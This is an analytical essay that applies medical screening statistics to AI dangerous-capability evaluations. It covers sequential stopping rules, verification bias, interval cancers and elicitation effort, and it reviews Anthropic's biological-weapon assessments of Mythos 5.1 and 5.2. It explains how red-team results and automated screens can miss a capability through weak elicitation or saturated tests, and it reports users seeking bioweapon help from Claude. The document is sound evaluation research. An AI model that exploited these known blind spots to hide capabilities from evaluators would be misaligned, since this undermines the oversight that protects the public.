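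Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, tested a different rule, developed at the UK's AI Security Institute, which ends a test when the range of plausible scores is narrow enough. In nine trials, each with about 200 questions asked ten times, the rule would have saved between 57% and 97% of the attempts. Scores from the shortened tests differed from those of the full tests by an average of 0.6 percentage points.

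These averages give little information about rare successes, which matter most for dangerous capabilities. When a model keeps failing, its estimated score soon looks precise, so Pilditch's method includes a safeguard that delays stopping when the measured success rate is close to zero. In a simulation with an actual success rate of 0.65%, the rule without the safeguard stopped after 120 attempts and estimated 2.7%. With the safeguard, it stopped after 910 attempts and estimated 0.8%. The shorter test overestimated the rate in this case, but at an actual rate of 0.65%, 120 independent attempts have a 46% chance of including no successes.

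A large reduction in attempts also doesn't show that a test catches what it should. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) used Wald's sequential test to check whether AI agents had got worse after a change, and needed 22 attempts per check instead of 100. But the agents passed every time, so the experiment could not show how often the shorter test would miss a real decline.

### Choosing questions during the test

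A test can also save effort by choosing each question in light of the previous answers. In item response theory, which comes from educational testing, a model has an ability θ and each question has a difficulty b. The simplest version gives the probability of a correct answer as

P = 1 ÷ [1 + exp(−a(θ − b))],

where a describes how sharply the questions separate strong from weak models. The information that a question provides about ability is a² × P × (1 − P), which is greatest when the model has an even chance of answering correctly. A question that the model has a 50% chance of getting right provides about five times as much information as one it has a 95% chance of getting right.

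*Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an adaptive test that uses medical questions. The program selects the first question at random and estimates the model's ability from the answer. It then selects the unused question that would provide the most information, updates the estimate, and repeats these steps until it meets a stopping rule.

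A small fraction of a test's questions can be enough to estimate ability or rank models. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) reports a reliable estimate of ability from 50 questions out of 37,682. In *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues (2026) ranked groups of four models on tasks such as summarising and translation, using about 2% of the questions. Their method's confident predictions about which of two models was better were right 99% of the time. By concentrating on models that were still hard to tell apart, the method used 32% fewer questions than an adaptive test of fixed length.

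Someone first has to measure the questions' difficulty by giving them all to other models. Balkır and colleagues estimate that about 70 models must take the test before it saves more work than this measurement required. A developer with ten candidates a year would need seven years to reach that number, and by then the questions would be far too easy.

Balkır and colleagues estimate a question's difficulty from the average score of earlier models, but their formula gives no finite value for a question that every earlier model got completely wrong. Those may be the questions that would reveal a new dangerous capability. The method also assumes a single underlying ability, so it may give a misleading estimate for a model with an unusual gap or strength. A developer could use an adaptive test for most of the screen and still give every model the hardest questions.

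Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used the records of earlier models to choose questions for a new one, and found that choosing at random sometimes worked better. Mistaken predictions about the new model can slow an adaptive test down.

### Repeated looks at the results

Stopping a test early is safe only if the error rates account for every look at the results. Suppose a tester compares two equally good models and declares a difference whenever a standard test gives a result that would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. Checking once gives a 5% false-alarm rate. Checking after each of five equal batches of questions raises it to about 14%, because each check is another opportunity for a false alarm.

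Arviv and colleagues used the statistician Stuart Pocock's correction, which sets a stricter standard at every look at the data. With five looks, the tester declares a difference only when chance would produce the result less than about 1.6% of the time. This keeps the overall false-alarm rate at 5%, but the tester has to fix the number of looks beforehand.

Hsu and Shekhar use a more flexible tool, a confidence sequence, which is a range of plausible scores that the tester updates after every question. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid only if the number of questions is chosen in advance. With a confidence sequence, there is at least a 95% chance that every range in the series contains the true score, so the tester can stop at any point. This guarantee requires wider ranges.

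#### Successive checkpoints of a model

Developers also test checkpoints, copies of a model saved at different stages of training. If ten checkpoints all lack a capability and the tests are independent, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, there is a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. A developer that investigates every high score accepts the extra false alarms to get several chances to catch a real capability.

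The reverse policy is much more dangerous. Suppose a screen misses 20% of capable models, and a developer runs it up to five times and accepts the first low score. If the errors are independent, the developer will clear a capable model 67% of the time.

Pooling results from different checkpoints can also cause misses, because Wald's test assumes a constant success rate. Suppose an early checkpoint fails 20 times in a row, and further training then raises the success rate to 20%. If the tester carries the old failures over, seven more failures in a row will end the test with a negative result. The improved model has a 21% chance of failing its first seven attempts, so the miss rate is at least 21% instead of the intended 1%. The tester should reset the likelihood ratio to 1 for each checkpoint.

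### When attempts are not independent

AI tasks are less alike than pieces from a production line. Suppose a model always succeeds on one-fifth of the tasks in a field and always fails the rest. If a tester draws 27 different tasks at random, the model has only a 0.2% chance of failing them all. If the tester instead draws one task at random and tries it 27 times, the model has an 80% chance of failing every time. Both tests consist of 27 attempts by a model with an average success rate of 20%, but Wald's error rates apply only to the test with different tasks.

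The order of the tasks matters for the same reason. If they run from hard to easy, a test may stop before it reaches anything the model can do. Pilditch recommends shuffling the tasks and notes that the AI Security Institute's testing software does not do this by default.

Shuffling and stricter bounds cannot correct a fault that affects every attempt, such as the inadequate computing budget in the earlier example of four evaluations. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluations, makes the related point that the chance of eventually breaking a model's safeguards depends on whether repeated attacks are near-identical, varied or adaptive. It recommends choosing the number of attempts in advance and reporting how success grows as they accumulate.

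### When one success is enough

The 5% success rate treated as tolerable in Wald's test may be too high. At that rate, someone who can try repeatedly and recognise success has a better than even chance of succeeding within 14 attempts, if the attempts are independent. For break-ins and other tasks where one success can do the harm, the tester needs to detect much lower rates.

A simpler sequential rule suits this case. Testers stop at the first success that experts can confirm, or after a number of attempts fixed in advance. With a limit of 300 attempts, this rule detects a model that succeeds on 1% of attempts about 95% of the time. It saves effort only on models that can do the task, since a model that keeps failing uses all 300 attempts.

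A run of failures limits the possible success rate but never shows that it is zero. If the rate is p, the probability of n independent failures is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate that still has a 5% chance of producing no successes:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n.

If all n trials fail, the 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate is about 3/n, which statisticians often call the rule of three. The limit is about 3% after 100 failures and about 0.1% after 3,000. After the 27 straight failures that end Wald's test, the exact limit is about 10.5%, so the test can rule out a success rate of 20% without showing that the rate is below 5%.

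Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, used this kind of calculation to ask when harmless results are good evidence of safety. On a published set of 520 harmful requests, a model that gives harmful answers 0.5% of the time is about 14 times as likely to give none as a model that does so 1% of the time, so a result with no harmful answers is strong evidence for the lower rate. If the two rates are 0.05% and 0.1%, the ratio is only about 1.3. Kaur concludes that no affordable benchmark of this kind can provide enough evidence when harms are very rare.

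More discriminating tests can provide more evidence per trial. Kaur gives the hypothetical example of a red-teaming campaign that would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. A single failed campaign would cut the odds that the model is dangerous by a factor of nine. Getting the same evidence from fixed requests, with harm rates of 0.1% for dangerous models and 0.05% for acceptable ones, would take about 4,400 requests.

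Kaur also stresses that a measured harm rate depends on the testing procedure as well as the model. The 3/n limit therefore applies only to the prompts, tools and computing budget that the testers used. If a model refuses all 3,000 test requests, the testers can conclude that it rarely complies with requests of that kind, but an attacker who uses a different method may succeed on the first attempt.

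## Finding out what a screen misses

A bowel screening programme can tell how many of the people it referred were healthy, because they had a colonoscopy. It has much less information about the people it cleared. In the first example, 20 people with the disease and 9,405 without it tested negative, and all of them got the same letter. If the screen had missed 60 people instead of 20, the programme's own results would not have shown it. Similarly, a developer that releases a model after it scores low on automated tests cannot tell from those scores whether the tests missed a capability.

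### Verification bias

Verification bias is the error in a screening test's measured accuracy that arises when mostly people who screen positive get the full assessment. If only they get it, every known case is one the screen caught, so the screen's sensitivity appears to be 100%.

Suppose 1,000 people take a screening test. All 100 who test positive get the full assessment, but only 90 of the 900 who test negative do.

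| | Cases | Non-cases | Not assessed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen positive | 60 | 40 | 0 | 100 |
| Screen negative | 9 | 81 | 810 | 900 |

The screen caught 60 of the 69 known cases, an apparent sensitivity of 87%. But the doctors looked at only a tenth of the people who tested negative. If the other 810 are like the 90, there are about 90 cases among the negatives, not nine. Begg and Greenes (1983), in *Assessment of Diagnostic Tests When Disease Verification Is Subject to Selection Bias*, gave the correction, which weights each group by its real size:

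sensitivity = P(positive) × P(case | positive) ÷ [P(positive) × P(case | positive) + P(negative) × P(case | negative)]

= 0.1 × 0.6 ÷ (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.06 ÷ 0.15 = 40%.

Specificity moves the other way. The uncorrected figure is 81 ÷ 121, or 67%, and the corrected one is 810 ÷ 850, or 95%.

The correction assumes that, among people with the same screen result, those who had the full assessment were no more likely to be cases than those who did not. That assumption fails if doctors chose the 90 because they had symptoms. If only 2% of the other 810 had the disease, the negatives would include about 25 cases, and the sensitivity would be about 70%. Doctors who record the symptoms can make the correction separately for people with and without them.

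Small numbers also make the estimate imprecise. Nine cases in 90 people are compatible with a true share of about 5% to 18%, which puts the sensitivity between roughly 27% and 57%.

Many studies do no follow-up test on people who screen negative. *Screening for colorectal cancer* (Hol, Wilschut and colleagues, 2009) reports a Dutch trial in which 2,975 people completed a stool test and only the 241 with at least 50 ng/ml of haemoglobin were referred for a colonoscopy. To estimate specificity, the researchers counted everyone who tested negative as healthy. This changes the estimate very little when a disease is rare. In the example of 10,000 people, it would give a specificity of 9,425 ÷ 9,920, or 95.01%, instead of the true 95%.

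Sensitivity has no such shortcut, because 20 missed cases are a tiny fraction of the people who test negative but a fifth of the people with the disease. Hol and colleagues reported detection rates instead. At a cutoff of 50 ng/ml, the test led to the discovery of cancer or an advanced precancerous growth in 3.2% of participants, and at 200 ng/ml it would have done so in 2.1%. These rates show that the higher cutoff finds about a third fewer cases, but not how many cases both cutoffs miss.

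### Biopsies for men with normal results

The Prostate Cancer Prevention Trial was mainly a drug trial, but it also checked directly for cancer in men who had screened negative. It randomly assigned 18,882 men to take finasteride or a placebo for seven years. Every year the men had a physical examination and a blood test for PSA, a protein made by the prostate. Doctors recommended a biopsy if a man's PSA was above 4.0 ng/ml or his examination was abnormal. At the end, the trial offered a biopsy to every man who had not been diagnosed with cancer, whatever his results.

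Thompson and colleagues reported in 2004 on 2,950 men in the placebo group who had a biopsy after seven years of normal results. The biopsies found cancer in 449 of them, or 15.2%. The share rose from 6.6% of men with a PSA of 0.5 ng/ml or less to 26.9% of those between 3.1 and 4.0, so no cutoff within the normal range separated men with cancer from men without it. A year later, the same researchers estimated that a cutoff of 4.1 had a sensitivity of only about 21% for prostate cancer of any kind.

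Only 67 of the 449 cancers were high-grade, and many of the others would probably never have caused symptoms. The 67 are therefore a better starting point for estimating how many dangerous cancers the PSA test missed.

### Cancers that appear between rounds

The Dutch bowel cancer screening programme looks for cancers its stool test missed by linking its screening records to the national cancer registry. It counts interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a negative test and before the next invitation, usually sent two years after the last. The programme relies on these later diagnoses because a health service cannot offer colonoscopies to two million people just to find out how well its stool test works.

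Breekveldt, Toes‐Zoutendijk and colleagues (2022), in *Factors associated with interval colorectal cancer after negative FIT*, did this for two rounds at the cutoff of 47 µg/g.

| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| People who tested negative | 2,153,582 | 703,895 |
| Interval cancers | 2,256 | 675 |
| Interval cancers per 10,000 negative tests | 10.4 | 9.6 |
| Cancers found through screening | 12,183 | 1,874 |
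| Sensitivity, as a share of all cancers found | 84.4% | 73.5% |
| Sensitivity, from the number of cancers expected | 76.4% | 79.1% |

The first estimate of sensitivity divides the cancers found through screening by all the cancers found, which gives 12,183 ÷ 14,439, or 84%, for the first round. The second uses cancer rates from before the programme existed. At those rates, 41.6 of every 10,000 participants would have developed symptoms and been diagnosed during the interval. Only 9.8 were, or 24% of the expected number, which suggests that screening had caught the other 76%.

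One of the two estimates implies that the test got better, and the other that it got worse. They probably differ because the first round found a backlog of cancers that had been growing unnoticed for years. Screening found 53 cancers per 10,000 people in the first round and 27 in the second, while the rate of interval cancers hardly changed, so the share caught by screening fell even though the test was the same.

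The number of interval cancers is also an imperfect measure of misses. Some interval cancers began after the test or grew unusually fast. Some cancers that the test missed caused no symptoms for two years and were counted as successes when the next round found them. The number still matters to patients. Among colon cancers in the first round, 28% of interval cancers had already spread to distant organs, compared with 7% of those found through screening.

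The chance of a miss varies a good deal with a person's exact reading. Of those just below the cutoff, with more than 40 µg/g, 1.1% had an interval cancer, about 18 times the rate among people with no measurable blood. But this group was so small that it accounted for only 5% of the interval cancers, while half occurred in people with no measurable blood.

### Easy cases and imperfect standards

Even a study that examines every negative can overstate a screen's sensitivity if it includes too many easy cases. Statisticians call this a spectrum effect. Suppose a test catches 95% of advanced cancers and 45% of early ones. In a hospital study where nine in ten cancers are advanced, the test's sensitivity is 90%. In a screening programme where half the cancers are early, it is 70%.

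The Dutch results show a similar difference. About half of the interval colon cancers were on the right side of the bowel, compared with 27% of the colon cancers found through screening. By the first method of estimating sensitivity, the stool test caught about 74% of right-sided cancers and nearly 90% of the rest. A study with few right-sided cancers would make the test look better than it is.

For AI, the easiest model to catch is one far above the threshold. Astra, for example, scored well above the indicative threshold on the virology questions. If Astra does have the capability, its score shows that the test can catch a strong example. The score is little evidence that the test would catch a model that has only just become able to help a novice, which is the one a developer most needs to catch.

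The reference standard, the best available judgement of who is a true case, can be wrong too. Suppose all 10,000 people in the first example had the full assessment, with its sensitivity of 0.95 and specificity of 0.98. It would label 293 people as cases, of whom 95 have the disease and 198 do not. If the two tests err independently, the screen would flag 76 of the 95 and about 10 of the 198. The screen's measured sensitivity would be 86 ÷ 293, or 29%, although its real sensitivity is 80%.

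Errors that the screen and the full assessment share make the screen look better than it is. If the full assessment raised no false alarms but missed the same 20 cases as the screen, the screen would seem to have caught every case. The same could happen in AI testing if experts worked with the same limited version of a model that the automated tests had used.

### What developers know about their own misses

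Anthropic skips laborious tests for models behind its frontier, which can lead to verification bias. It explains in the *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 that such tests are "unlikely to produce results that would change the risk assessment". Skipping them is a sensible way to use scarce experts, but the models most likely to go without a full assessment are those Anthropic already expects to be safe, so it gets little chance to find out how often that expectation is wrong.

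OpenAI could apply the Begg and Greenes correction if it regularly used its discretion to order deep dives on models with low scores and recorded why it chose each one.

Estimating sensitivity also requires true cases, which are hard to find. The higher of Anthropic's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons is the ability to replace the rare specialists needed to create new ones. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 all fell short of it. If those judgements are right, a test's sensitivity to this ability can't be measured on these models, however many experts examine them, because none of them is a true case.

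At the lower threshold, which concerns known weapons, precaution makes it harder to measure how accurate the automated tests are. Decisions like Anthropic's about its strongest models, or OpenAI's to treat Astra as High, protect the public if the capability is real, but they do not establish whether the tests were right. A developer therefore cannot add these models to the "cases" column of a table.

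#### Misuse found after release

The closest equivalent to an interval cancer in AI testing is evidence that a model gave dangerous help after its developer had cleared it. Anthropic looks for misuse, and in September 2026 it disclosed that it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*.

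These cases are hard to count as misses because a suspicious user shows only that somebody wanted help, whereas a tumour found after a negative test is the disease itself. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that it is uncertain whether one military institution's research was meant for a weapon. It also reports Anthropic's view that evaluations in 2025 had shown its older models could not yet give meaningful help with dangerous biological research. To test that conclusion, investigators would have to find out what an older model contributed to a project and whether the users could have managed without it.

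The Dutch registry also records nearly every cancer in the country, whoever diagnoses it. A developer sees only what its own monitoring picks up, and it cannot see what people do with a model they have downloaded. A year without a confirmed case is therefore much weaker evidence than a year without interval cancers would be.

### The assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1

With Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026, the screen no longer separated models and the decision passed to the experts. Anthropic already treated the model as past the lower biological threshold, so the open question was whether it had passed the higher one. Anthropic had also found that question hard for the previous model, Mythos 5, calling its verdict "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models.

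Anthropic ran five kinds of automated test. The first three in the table concern the lower threshold and the last two the higher one.

| Automated test | Level that Anthropic considers notable | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Virology questions with images | 0.221, the experts' average | 0.58 |
| Designing DNA that evades suppliers' safety checks | All 10 pathogens by at least one method | 1 of 10 |
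| Modelling and designing RNA sequences | 75th percentile of 57 skilled people | Above it |
| Predicting which virus shells assemble | Score of a specialised protein model | Above it |

The one low result is hard to interpret. Anthropic warns that the DNA test's automatic grading may reject some valid approaches and pass some designs that would not produce a working virus. Anthropic plans to drop the test.

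Both tests for the higher threshold were therefore positive, and one of the model's eight attempts at the RNA task beat the best human at prediction. Anthropic did not conclude that the model had crossed the threshold. It described the automated tests as "necessary but not sufficient" for a decision about models of this class.

When a screen is so saturated that every new frontier model scores above the cutoff, whether dangerous or not, its sensitivity among those models is 100% and its specificity is zero. A positive result then doesn't change the odds that a model has the capability. Since the screen sends every model to the second stage, only the experts there can miss a dangerous one, and their sensitivity becomes the important number.

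Recent models had passed the best human results on many of the automated tasks Anthropic used to assess AI research ability, so it did not run those tasks on Mythos 5.1. It relied mainly on its staff's experience, as it had with Opus 5.

#### What the experts found

Specialists in biological and chemical defence used the model to develop attack scenarios and then rated its help from 0 to 4, where 4 meant rare insights of the kind a world-leading expert could offer. Nobody gave it a 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, which meant specific information that saves an expert time. Two chemists considered the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0.

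Reviewers praised the model's handling of logistics and scientific literature. They also found yield and dose figures that turned out to be guesses, scaling errors of a factor of ten or more, and plans that were too optimistic until someone challenged them. The model rarely produced new ideas and tended to arrive at the same design however people prompted it. Anthropic considered these weaknesses disqualifying because a team without a top specialist might not notice the errors.

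A separate exercise gave a more worrying result. Five PhD biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two of the biologists specialised in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. The specialists' teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of the nine participants who gave an opinion said the task would have been impossible without the model.

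Anthropic agreed with the organisers that, in this scenario, generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise. This result is close to what the higher threshold describes, but a plant pathologist is not one of the world's few leading weapons specialists, and defending a crop is a different task.

#### How much the evidence can bear

These groups are very small. None of the three chemists gave the model the top rating of 4, but by the calculation behind the rule of three, that result is compatible with as many as 63% of qualified chemists doing so. The gap between ratings of 0 and 3 also suggests that the rating depends heavily on the person using the model. Anthropic says that getting the most scientific help out of a model is error-prone even for experienced researchers.

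Five teams were also too few to show whether specialists do better than generalists. Even if both specialist teams had beaten all three generalist teams, the probability of that happening by chance would have been one in ten, because there are ten ways to pick two teams out of five. The graders' failure to tell the two groups apart is therefore weak evidence that the generalists were as good.

The testers also generally used an earlier version of the model, which Anthropic had trained to refuse less. Anthropic suspected that this version's weaknesses were somewhat more pronounced than those of the released one, and said this modestly reduced its confidence. Testing a weaker version is more likely to miss a capability than to find one the released model lacks. The automated RNA test may also have understated the model's capability, since the model was limited to two hours and a million tokens,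 and higher limits can raise scores.

Anthropic's conclusion that Mythos 5.1 fell short of the higher threshold is still plausible, because the reviewers described specific errors and found similar ones in several exercises. A mistake would also have had smaller consequences than one would expect from a false negative, because Anthropic restricted access to advanced biology help anyway, using the same expanded safeguards it had chosen for Mythos 5.

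Anthropic was less cautious about influence operations. A version of Mythos 5.1 with fewer refusals scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and the people being manipulated were simulated. Those are good reasons to doubt a high score, but they are also reasons to run a full assessment, and the score is the best evidence available until someone does.

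#### The next model

In November, Anthropic reached the same biological conclusion about Mythos 5.2 after a larger exercise. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the main results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the model's system card. Each of two scenarios had 16 participants, and 27 of the 32 said they could not have completed the task in 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without it, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overrated the novelty of small variations on existing work.

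Mowshowitz agreed with the decision and thought it unlikely that such a modest improvement had crossed the threshold, but objected to the method. Anthropic had not made clear what higher result would have changed its mind, and Mowshowitz doubted that a series of such judgements would catch, in advance, the model that did cross the threshold.

The objection has some merit because Anthropic often judges one model against another. It cleared Opus 5.5 partly because that model "differed only modestly" from Mythos 5.1, which it had described as a modest advance on Mythos 5. Several modest advances can add up to a large one. A bowel screening programme avoids this problem by comparing the blood in each sample with a fixed amount. Experts could likewise write down beforehand which errors a model would have to stop making, or how feasible its plans would have to be, before they called it a substitute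 for a specialist.

### Checking low-scoring models at random

One way to measure what a screen misses is to send a random sample of screen-negative models to the experts. The main weakness of the Begg and Greenes correction is doubt about why particular models were picked, and random selection removes that doubt.

A developer tests too few models to learn quickly how often its screen misses dangerous ones. Suppose it screens ten models a year, six score low, and it fully assesses one of those six. If one low-scoring model in ten is dangerous, the developer has a 41% chance of picking a dangerous one within five years. Five harmless results in a row would be compatible with up to 45% of low-scoring models being dangerous. The developer would need 29 assessments for a 95% chance of picking at least one dangerous model. Five developers that pooled their results could do that in about six years,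 but by then the models and the tests would have changed.

The chance of catching a miss in a particular cleared model doesn't usually justify checking it, either. If a miss would be serious enough to justify assessing one cleared model for its own sake, the developer should assess all of them.

The better argument for random checks is that a developer that found even a single miss could investigate why the automated tests had failed and then look for the same fault in its other results. Staff who know that experts may examine any low-scoring model also have a reason to run the automated tests carefully. If a model runs only on the developer's own computers, the developer can do the check after release without delaying it, though the check can then only limit the harm from a miss.

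The Dutch readings suggest how to choose the sample. Among models below the cutoff, those closest to it are probably the most likely to be dangerous, so checking them should find more misses per assessment. But half of the Dutch interval cancers occurred in people with no measurable blood, and a dangerous model could likewise score very low, for example because of a fault in the test software. A developer that checked only models near the cutoff would not find such cases. It could sample those models at a higher rate than the rest and weight the results to correct for the difference.

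A developer can get a larger sample by testing a screen on many tasks instead of many models. Suppose a model succeeds at 100 of 400 automated tasks. Experts take 60 of the 300 failures at random, change the instructions and tools, and get the model to succeed at 12. If the other failures are similar, the model can do about 60 of the 300. The automated run therefore detected 100 of about 160 tasks within the model's ability, a sensitivity of 63%. The estimate includes only the abilities those experts could elicit, and it covers separate tasks rather than the whole process of making a weapon. But a developer could produce it for every major model, including those it does not send for a full assessment.

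## Conditions that are detected and capabilities that are elicited

When a colonoscopy finds a cancer soon after a negative stool test, the cancer was almost certainly there when the patient took the stool test. When a model fails a task and then succeeds after experts change its instructions and tools, it is harder to say what was there during the first attempt. The model's weights, the numbers set by training, are the same in both attempts, and only the instructions and tools differ.

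### What the difference consists of

A better laboratory is more likely to find a tumour, but testing does not affect whether the tumour exists. In the formulas so far, the tester's effort could change a test's sensitivity but not the number of true cases.

A capability is a disposition, meaning what the model would do under suitable conditions. Sugar is soluble in the same sense: it would dissolve in water, whether or not anyone ever puts it there. For a model, the suitable conditions need spelling out. They are the elicitation, which means the prompts, tools, computing budget and training that a tester uses to bring out what the model can do. Let p(e) be the model's success rate at a dangerous task with elicitation e, and let E be all the elicitation that a realistic attacker could manage. Then

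capability = the highest p(e) for any e in E

elicitation gap = capability − p(e₀),

where e₀ is the elicitation that the tester actually used. If a model succeeds 2% of the time with a small budget and 30% of the time with the best tools an attacker could get, a tester with the small budget leaves a gap of 28 percentage points. As long as e₀ is something an attacker could do, the gap can't be negative, so too little effort always understates the capability. A tester who uses means that no attacker has can overstate it.

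The choice of E also affects which models count as true cases. Two developers could agree on every test result for a model and still disagree about whether it has the capability, because one assumes a lone attacker with $1,000 and the other assumes a government with $10 million. Pathologists sometimes disagree about a borderline growth, but their disagreement doesn't come from different assumptions about who is looking for it.

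A model's weights are fixed at the time of testing, much as a tumour is at the time of a scan, and they are the basis of whatever the model can do. If testers could read abilities directly from the weights, they could detect a capability without eliciting it, but nobody can yet do this reliably. Many medical tests also work by provoking a response.

### The exercise heart test

Narrowed coronary arteries often supply enough blood to the heart at rest but not when it works hard. In an exercise test, the patient walks on a treadmill that gets faster and steeper while an electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity. The ECG usually shows signs of the narrowing only if the patient exercises hard enough. Doctors can also inject dye into the arteries and take X-rays, which show the narrowing itself whether or not the patient exercises.

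Many laboratories therefore look for a minimum heart rate, usually 85% of the maximum predicted for the patient's age. The most common formula for that maximum is 220 minus age, so a 60-year-old has to reach 0.85 × 160, or 136 beats a minute. If the patient stops before reaching the target and the ECG looks normal, doctors commonly call the test non-diagnostic, meaning neither positive nor negative. A clear abnormality at a lower heart rate still counts as positive.

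*Effect of exercise level on the ability of thallium-201 tomographic imaging* shows how much a patient's effort can affect a test result. It compares scans of blood flow in the heart from 164 patients who exercised adequately and 108 who did not. The table gives the share of patients with narrowed arteries in whom the scan found a defect.

| Narrowed arteries | Adequate exercise | Too little exercise |
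|---|---|---|
| One | 74% | 52% |
| Two | 88% | 84% |
| Three | 98% | 79% |

This comparison may exaggerate the effect, because the adequate group included anyone whose ECG had turned positive, at any heart rate. *Influence of exercise intensity on the presence, distribution, and size of thallium-201* (1992) avoids the problem by testing the same 22 heart patients twice. They first exercised to their limit, then at least two days later exercised to 70% of the heart rate they had reached. The first scan showed reduced blood flow in all 22 patients. The second showed it in 20, but the affected areas were smaller and the reduction was milder. In people with less advanced disease, a weaker signal could more easily disappear.

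Heart disease itself sometimes makes patients stop early, which can hide the effect of stopping on the test's sensitivity. In *Comparison of exercise electrocardiography and stress perfusion CMR*, a study of women, the ECG detected heart disease in six of the 14 women with the disease who reached the target heart rate (43%) and four of the six who did not (67%). With so few women, the difference may be due to chance. But seven of the 19 women who fell short of the target had chest pain, and four of those seven had the disease.

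#### What happens to the non-diagnostic results

*Diagnostic and prognostic comparison of stress electrocardiogram, cardiovascular magnetic resonance* (Bisaccia, Swoboda and colleagues, 2025) reports on 580 patients with chest pain who had both an exercise ECG and X-rays of the arteries. The ECG was positive in 251, negative in 73 and inconclusive in 256, because the patient had not exercised enough or the changes were borderline.

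If inconclusive results count as negative, the ECG's sensitivity is 68.3% and its specificity is 72.5%. If they are left out, sensitivity is above 90% and specificity is roughly 40%, based on the predictive values that Bisaccia and colleagues report. The same figures imply that at least 56 of the 71 people whose disease the ECG missed had an inconclusive result rather than a clear negative. A doctor who orders another test after an inconclusive result therefore has a chance to catch most of the people whom a yes-or-no reading would have missed.

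Studies that don't explain how they handled non-diagnostic results are hard to interpret. *Screening for Asymptomatic Coronary Artery Disease via Exercise Stress Testing*, a review of tests in people with diabetes, found an average sensitivity of 73% in studies that excluded non-diagnostic tests and 43% in studies that did not mention them.

#### How good the 85% rule is

The 85% rule is cruder than its wide use suggests. According to Carluccio, Bressan and colleagues (2026), in *Exercise Stress Testing in Clinical Cardiology*, the rule began as a safety limit for people with heart disease and only later came to define a maximal test. Most healthy people pass 85% with moderate effort, and in one study almost half of the abnormal ECG events occurred above that level. Carluccio and colleagues therefore recommend continuing the test until the patient is exhausted.

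Almaadawy, Uretsky and colleagues (2024), in *Target Heart Rate Formulas for Exercise Stress Testing*, write that actual maximum heart rates differ by 20 to 30 beats per minute among people of the same age. A stricter measure of effort compares the carbon dioxide a patient breathes out with the oxygen taken in. By that measure, only about half of the patients in one study who had reached 85% of their predicted maximum heart rate had made a maximal effort. In another study, most people could continue for three and a half minutes after reaching 85%, and the average change in their ECG nearly doubled. The extra effort may also have caused some false alarms.

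### Breathing tests and hormone tests

The standard breathing test, spirometry, depends even more on the patient's cooperation. The patient takes the deepest possible breath and blows it all out as fast as possible. If less than about 70% of the air comes out in the first second, the airways are probably narrowed. Suppose a patient with narrowed airways can blow out 3.2 litres, 2.0 of them in the first second. The ratio is 63%, which is abnormal. If the patient stops early, at 2.7 litres, the ratio becomes 74% and the airways look normal. A shallow first breath can cause the opposite mistake, by making healthy lungs look small.

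American and European lung specialists have a joint standard for an adequate lung-function test. The patient has to start sharply and, in most cases, keep blowing until the flow has almost stopped or 15 seconds have passed. The technician needs at least three acceptable blows, and in adults the best two should agree to within 150 millilitres. Agreement is a useful check because few people can hold back by the same amount each time. It would be a poor check on an AI test, since a model given too little computing power may fail in much the same way on every run.

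Some hormone tests depend on a strong enough stimulus rather than on the patient's effort. To test whether the pituitary gland can trigger the release of cortisol, a stress hormone, doctors can inject insulin to lower the patient's blood sugar, which makes a healthy body release cortisol. The usual rule is that blood sugar must fall below about 2.2 millimoles per litre. If it doesn't, a weak cortisol response doesn't show a pituitary problem, because the body had little stimulus to respond to.

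A simpler test bypasses the pituitary by injecting a copy of the hormone that the pituitary sends to the adrenal glands, which make cortisol. The standard dose of 250 micrograms is far stronger than the natural signal. For some weeks after the pituitary is damaged, the adrenal glands may still respond well to the injection, even though the body can no longer produce the hormone itself. The test then overstates how well the patient's body can make cortisol in daily life, much as a tester with tools that no attacker has could overstate a model's danger.

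A weak stimulus usually makes a response look smaller than it could be. In the hormone tests, a missing response is the sign of disease, so a weak stimulus causes false alarms. In the exercise test, the response is the sign of disease, so too little effort causes misses. A test for a dangerous capability is like the exercise test because weak elicitation causes misses.

### The missing standard of effort

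Doctors elicit as well as detect, so the main remaining difference from AI testing is that doctors have a known standard of adequate effort. The standard may be rough, like the 85% rule, but they choose it before the test and can check whether the patient met it separately from the result. A heart rate of 110 shows that a 60-year-old has not worked hard enough, whatever the ECG looks like. For the heart, doctors can also check the result by looking at the arteries directly.

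AI testers have no agreed standard of this kind. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* calls elicitation "part science, part craft" and describes current methods as often inconsistent and hard to transfer between models and tasks. The institute wrote a checklist for its own staff that includes running a pilot study, fixing obvious failures and trying different prompts, but it argues that the wider field still needs to establish shared practices. OpenAI's framework calls for the model's highest settings and the best available tools, but it sets no minimum comparable to a target heart rate.

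Many researchers do not report the effort. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) examined academic papers that tested language models. Among the full papers on models with a reasoning mode, which lets a model work through a problem before answering, only 21.2% disclosed whether that mode was on. These were not developers' safety reports, but readers need this information to judge what a model can do, just as a cardiologist needs the heart rate.

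### What a larger computing budget brings out

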